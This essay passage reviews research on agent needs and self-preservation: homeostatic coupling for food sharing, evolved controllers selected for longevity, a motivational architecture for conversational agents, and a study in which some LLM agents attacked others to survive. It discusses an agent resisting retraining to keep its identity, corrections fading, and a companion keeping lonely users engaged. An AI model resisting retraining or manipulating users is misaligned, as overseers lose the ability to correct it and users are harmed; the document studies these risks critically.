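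The agent with the food earned rewards for reducing its drive. In one condition, it could see its partner's energy. In another, it couldn't, but the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own, a method they call *homeostatic coupling*. A third condition combined the two.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, a 2025 extension of the work, gives the formula for drive, which is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3 when it is low. If only the partner is hungry, passing food reduces a coupled agent's drive by about 1.47, half of the partner's improvement. The agent also forgoes eating, which gives it a 10% chance of becoming hungry and raises its drive by about 0.29 on average. The coupled agent should therefore share. For an agent without coupling, sharing brings the same average increase in drive and no reduction, even if it can clearly see that its partner is hungry.

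Simulated agents that only saw their partner's state rarely shared food, and their episodes stayed short. Coupled agents kept themselves and their partners fed. Those that couldn't see their partner's energy passed food very often, apparently as a precaution, while those that could see it passed food mainly when the partner needed it.

In a harder version, the food is at one end of a row of five squares and the partner is at the other, so the agent has to carry food across. The 2025 experiments also stopped giving the agent direct access to its partner's energy level. Instead, each agent displayed an "expression", a list of five numbers that depended on its energy. The agent learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then interpreted its partner's expression in the same way. These are the average numbers of steps for which both agents stayed within their energy limits:

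| Condition | Trained to interpret expressions | Not trained to interpret them |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the partner's expression | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Shares the partner's estimated drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

The ranges cover two ways of presenting the expression to the agent. A partner that started at its set point and never got food would last about 333 steps, so seeing its hunger alone doesn't seem to have led the agent to help. With coupling, both agents survived several times longer. Even agents with untrained, essentially random interpretations did much better when coupled, which *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* doesn't fully explain.

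An episode stopped when the partner starved, so the uncoupled agents also let their own episodes end. This fits the second row of the shutdown table, in which an agent near its set point has almost nothing to gain from continuing. Neither study tested shutdown directly, though.

The agents learned to interpret expressions, but the researchers built in the coupling and set its weight at 0.5. They never removed it, so we don't know whether the agents would keep sharing without it. An agent that went on learning without the coupling would probably stop sharing, because in the simplest world eating is always better for its own energy.

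Expressions are also easier to interpret than they would be in practice, because both agents turn energy into expressions in exactly the same way. What an agent learns about itself is therefore true of its partner. A machine that learned about feelings from its own battery might badly misread a person.

A more basic problem is that these experiments test the effect of coupling but not of vulnerability, because they include no comparison with an agent that had no needs of its own and earned rewards only for its partner's wellbeing. In the simplest world, such an agent would have no reason to keep any food for itself. Needs might help an agent stay in working order so that it can help others, but a machine with a reliable power supply may not require them for that.

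### Controllers selected because they last

Designers might also create self-preserving agents unintentionally. According to a Quillette article, natural selection gets surprisingly little attention in debates about catastrophic AI risk. If some versions of a system last longer and leave more copies, the traits that helped them last will spread, even if none of them has a goal of surviving.

In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) studied this kind of selection in a simulated Petri dish. Borrowing Freud's terms, Shkolnikov proposes an "id" that would determine whether an agent continues, stops or changes what it is doing, and an "ego", a language model, that would work out how to do it. The experiment tested only a very simple id, with no language model.

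A small simulated body moves around the dish, where one of two sources contains food. A fixed mechanism pushes the body towards a rough estimate of the food's position, and a controller adds its own push. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly near food. When it expires, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller takes over the same body. Controllers get no reward for finding food and can't observe how much time they have left. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes a similar approach with simulated animals that have to find food and water, and that change only through mutation.

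Shkolnikov ran each test three times, with 2,048 lineages of controllers in each run, and measured how much of the time the bodies spent near food:

- **World 1.** The rough estimate was good enough to bring the body close to the food. Shkolnikov expected the controllers to steer with their sensors, but selection favoured a nearly constant backward push. This kept the body too slow for its heading to update, and it settled just inside the feeding area.
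- **World 2.** The estimate was out of date, so a constant push could keep the body near food at most 40.5% of the time. Controllers with 20 adjustable numbers now came to use the food sensor, and reached 68%, 74% and 86% in the three runs. A steering controller that Shkolnikov had built by hand reached 67%.
- **World 3.** Halfway through, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in the food sensor. Populations that could no longer mutate fell below 1%, while those that could recovered to above 40.5% in all three runs. In another test the food moved to the other source. The populations that could still mutate reached 80%, 54% and 72%, compared with 43%, 17% and 20% for those that couldn't.

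The hand-built steering controller did better than the backward push in World 1 too, so selection apparently arrived at the push because it was easier to find. Shkolnikov says at one point that selection chose it because it prolonged the controllers' lives more effectively than steering did, which doesn't fit that result. In the terms used for the earlier experiments, the push was a harmless missed optimum, but it shows that selecting for survival does not determine how a system will survive.

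In World 3, the populations that had stopped adapting relied on a sensor that now misled them, which shows why a designer might want an agent to keep adapting. But continued adaptation could also weaken a safety rule if breaking the rule helped the system survive. Shkolnikov regards this as a risk that the experiment implies but did not test.

The experiment doesn't show an individual controller trying to survive or any system avoiding shutdown, and Shkolnikov has not tested the proposed combination of an id with a language model. In such a system, a simple component could supply the persistence and the language model the ability to plan. Self-preservation wouldn't then have to start from clever reasoning, whereas in Omohundro's argument it does. If the system could copy itself, switching off one copy would not stop the others. Shkolnikov therefore recommends keeping permissions, credentials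 and control over copying outside the part that adapts.

### Needs for a conversational agent

Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, propose giving conversational agents needs such as competence, reducing uncertainty, affiliation, legitimacy and nurturing. Each need has a target range, so the agent shouldn't, for example, try to nurture its user without limit. The strength of an urge is

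urge = importance × φ(target − current level)

where φ is a function that can make large shortages much more pressing than small ones. As Mikeda and Goertzel suggest, φ could be an S-shaped curve. An urge would then fade as the agent went past its target, but nothing in this formula would push it back. Keeping the agent within a range would require another urge or a penalty for excess.

The needs affect how the agent thinks as well as what it does. For instance, they set its level of arousal and how much detail it considers. The agent then interprets the situation and chooses an action, such as "empathise, then clarify", before the language model writes a reply. The software records these steps, so a developer can check which need led to the reply, provided the language model carried out the chosen action. This is harder to check when a motive is hidden in a network's weights.

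Mikeda and Goertzel criticise an earlier system, Desire-Driven Autonomy, because its desires exist only as text in a prompt. In their own system, needs are lasting variables in the software, which partly answers Zare's objection that a model can ignore a sentence about its needs.

None of the listed needs is for survival, but self-preservation is part of one of the design's two higher-level goals, which Mikeda and Goertzel take from an earlier framework called MetaMo. "Transcendence" favours exploration and growth, while "individuation" favours self-preservation, a coherent identity and respect for safety limits. The aims within individuation can conflict. If an operator wants to retrain the agent, respecting safety limits is a reason to accept, but keeping a coherent identity is a reason to resist.

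MetaMo also requires small differences in the agent's motivational state to shrink from one update to the next, apart from a small allowance. If each update halves a difference, a disturbance of 8 units falls to 4, then 2, then 1. This should protect against some kinds of goal drift. But if a user tried to correct the agent's priorities by talking to it, the correction could fade in the same way unless someone also changed the agent's targets.

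Social needs also have risks. An AI companion with a need for affiliation might have a reason to keep a lonely user talking when the user would be better off seeing friends. Tying the agent's needs to the user's wellbeing might help, but only if the agent could judge that wellbeing correctly.

### Survival behaviour without built-in needs

Language models may act to preserve themselves even if nobody gives them a need. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models in a simulated world where both moving and standing still used energy. The instructions described the rules, including that an agent died when it ran out of energy and could kill other agents to take theirs, but did not tell the agents to survive.

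In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In another, a single agent had instructions to collect some treasure, but had to cross poison to reach it. The table shows how often agents attacked in the first test, how often they did so after the researchers added a sentence saying they were players in a simulation game, and how often they followed the instruction to cross the poison:

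| Model | Attacked | Attacked in a "game" | Crossed the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

When a safe route to the treasure existed, every model except GPT-4o mini followed the instruction every time. In 83% of the first tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the other agent energy rather than attacking it.

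Masumori and Ikegami describe this as evidence of "genuine survival instincts". They think the models picked up these tendencies from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. But they leave open whether the models formed real goals or were matching patterns in text.

The effect of the word "game" could support either view. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in a game because its attacks outside the game had reflected a real instinct. But the sentence mentioning a game didn't change the agent's energy or the consequences of running out. If one sentence removed most of the attacks, perhaps the model was writing what a desperate character would do without that sentence, and what a game player would do with it. The evidence for any effect is weak. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only six runs per condition. If the wording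 made no difference, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would still occur about 8% of the time.

The results of the two tests also don't fit a single survival motive very well. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its runs but always walked into the poison when told to. Three of the models that usually refused to cross the poison never attacked. A model might value survival less than following instructions, or less than avoiding harm to others, but then we would need a different explanation for each model.

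Refusing to cross the poison isn't clear evidence that the agent valued survival for its own sake, because a dead agent can't collect treasure. The instructions said that an agent stepping on the poison would die "soon", so the agent may have doubted that it would reach the treasure first. To separate the two motives, the researchers could have told the agent that it would certainly reach the treasure before dying, or that another agent would collect the treasure if it died. An agent that still refused would be protecting itself for some other reason. The attack test is better in this respect, because the agents had no task that required them to survive.

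Researchers could also test the imitation explanation by removing the survival story from the instructions. Masumori and Ikegami tried milder wording for the attack and got similar results, but the agents still had "energy" and could still "die". The instructions could instead describe only a counter, with an agent getting no more turns once its counter reached zero. If an agent still took points from its neighbour to keep its own counter up, that behaviour would be harder to explain as imitation of survival stories.
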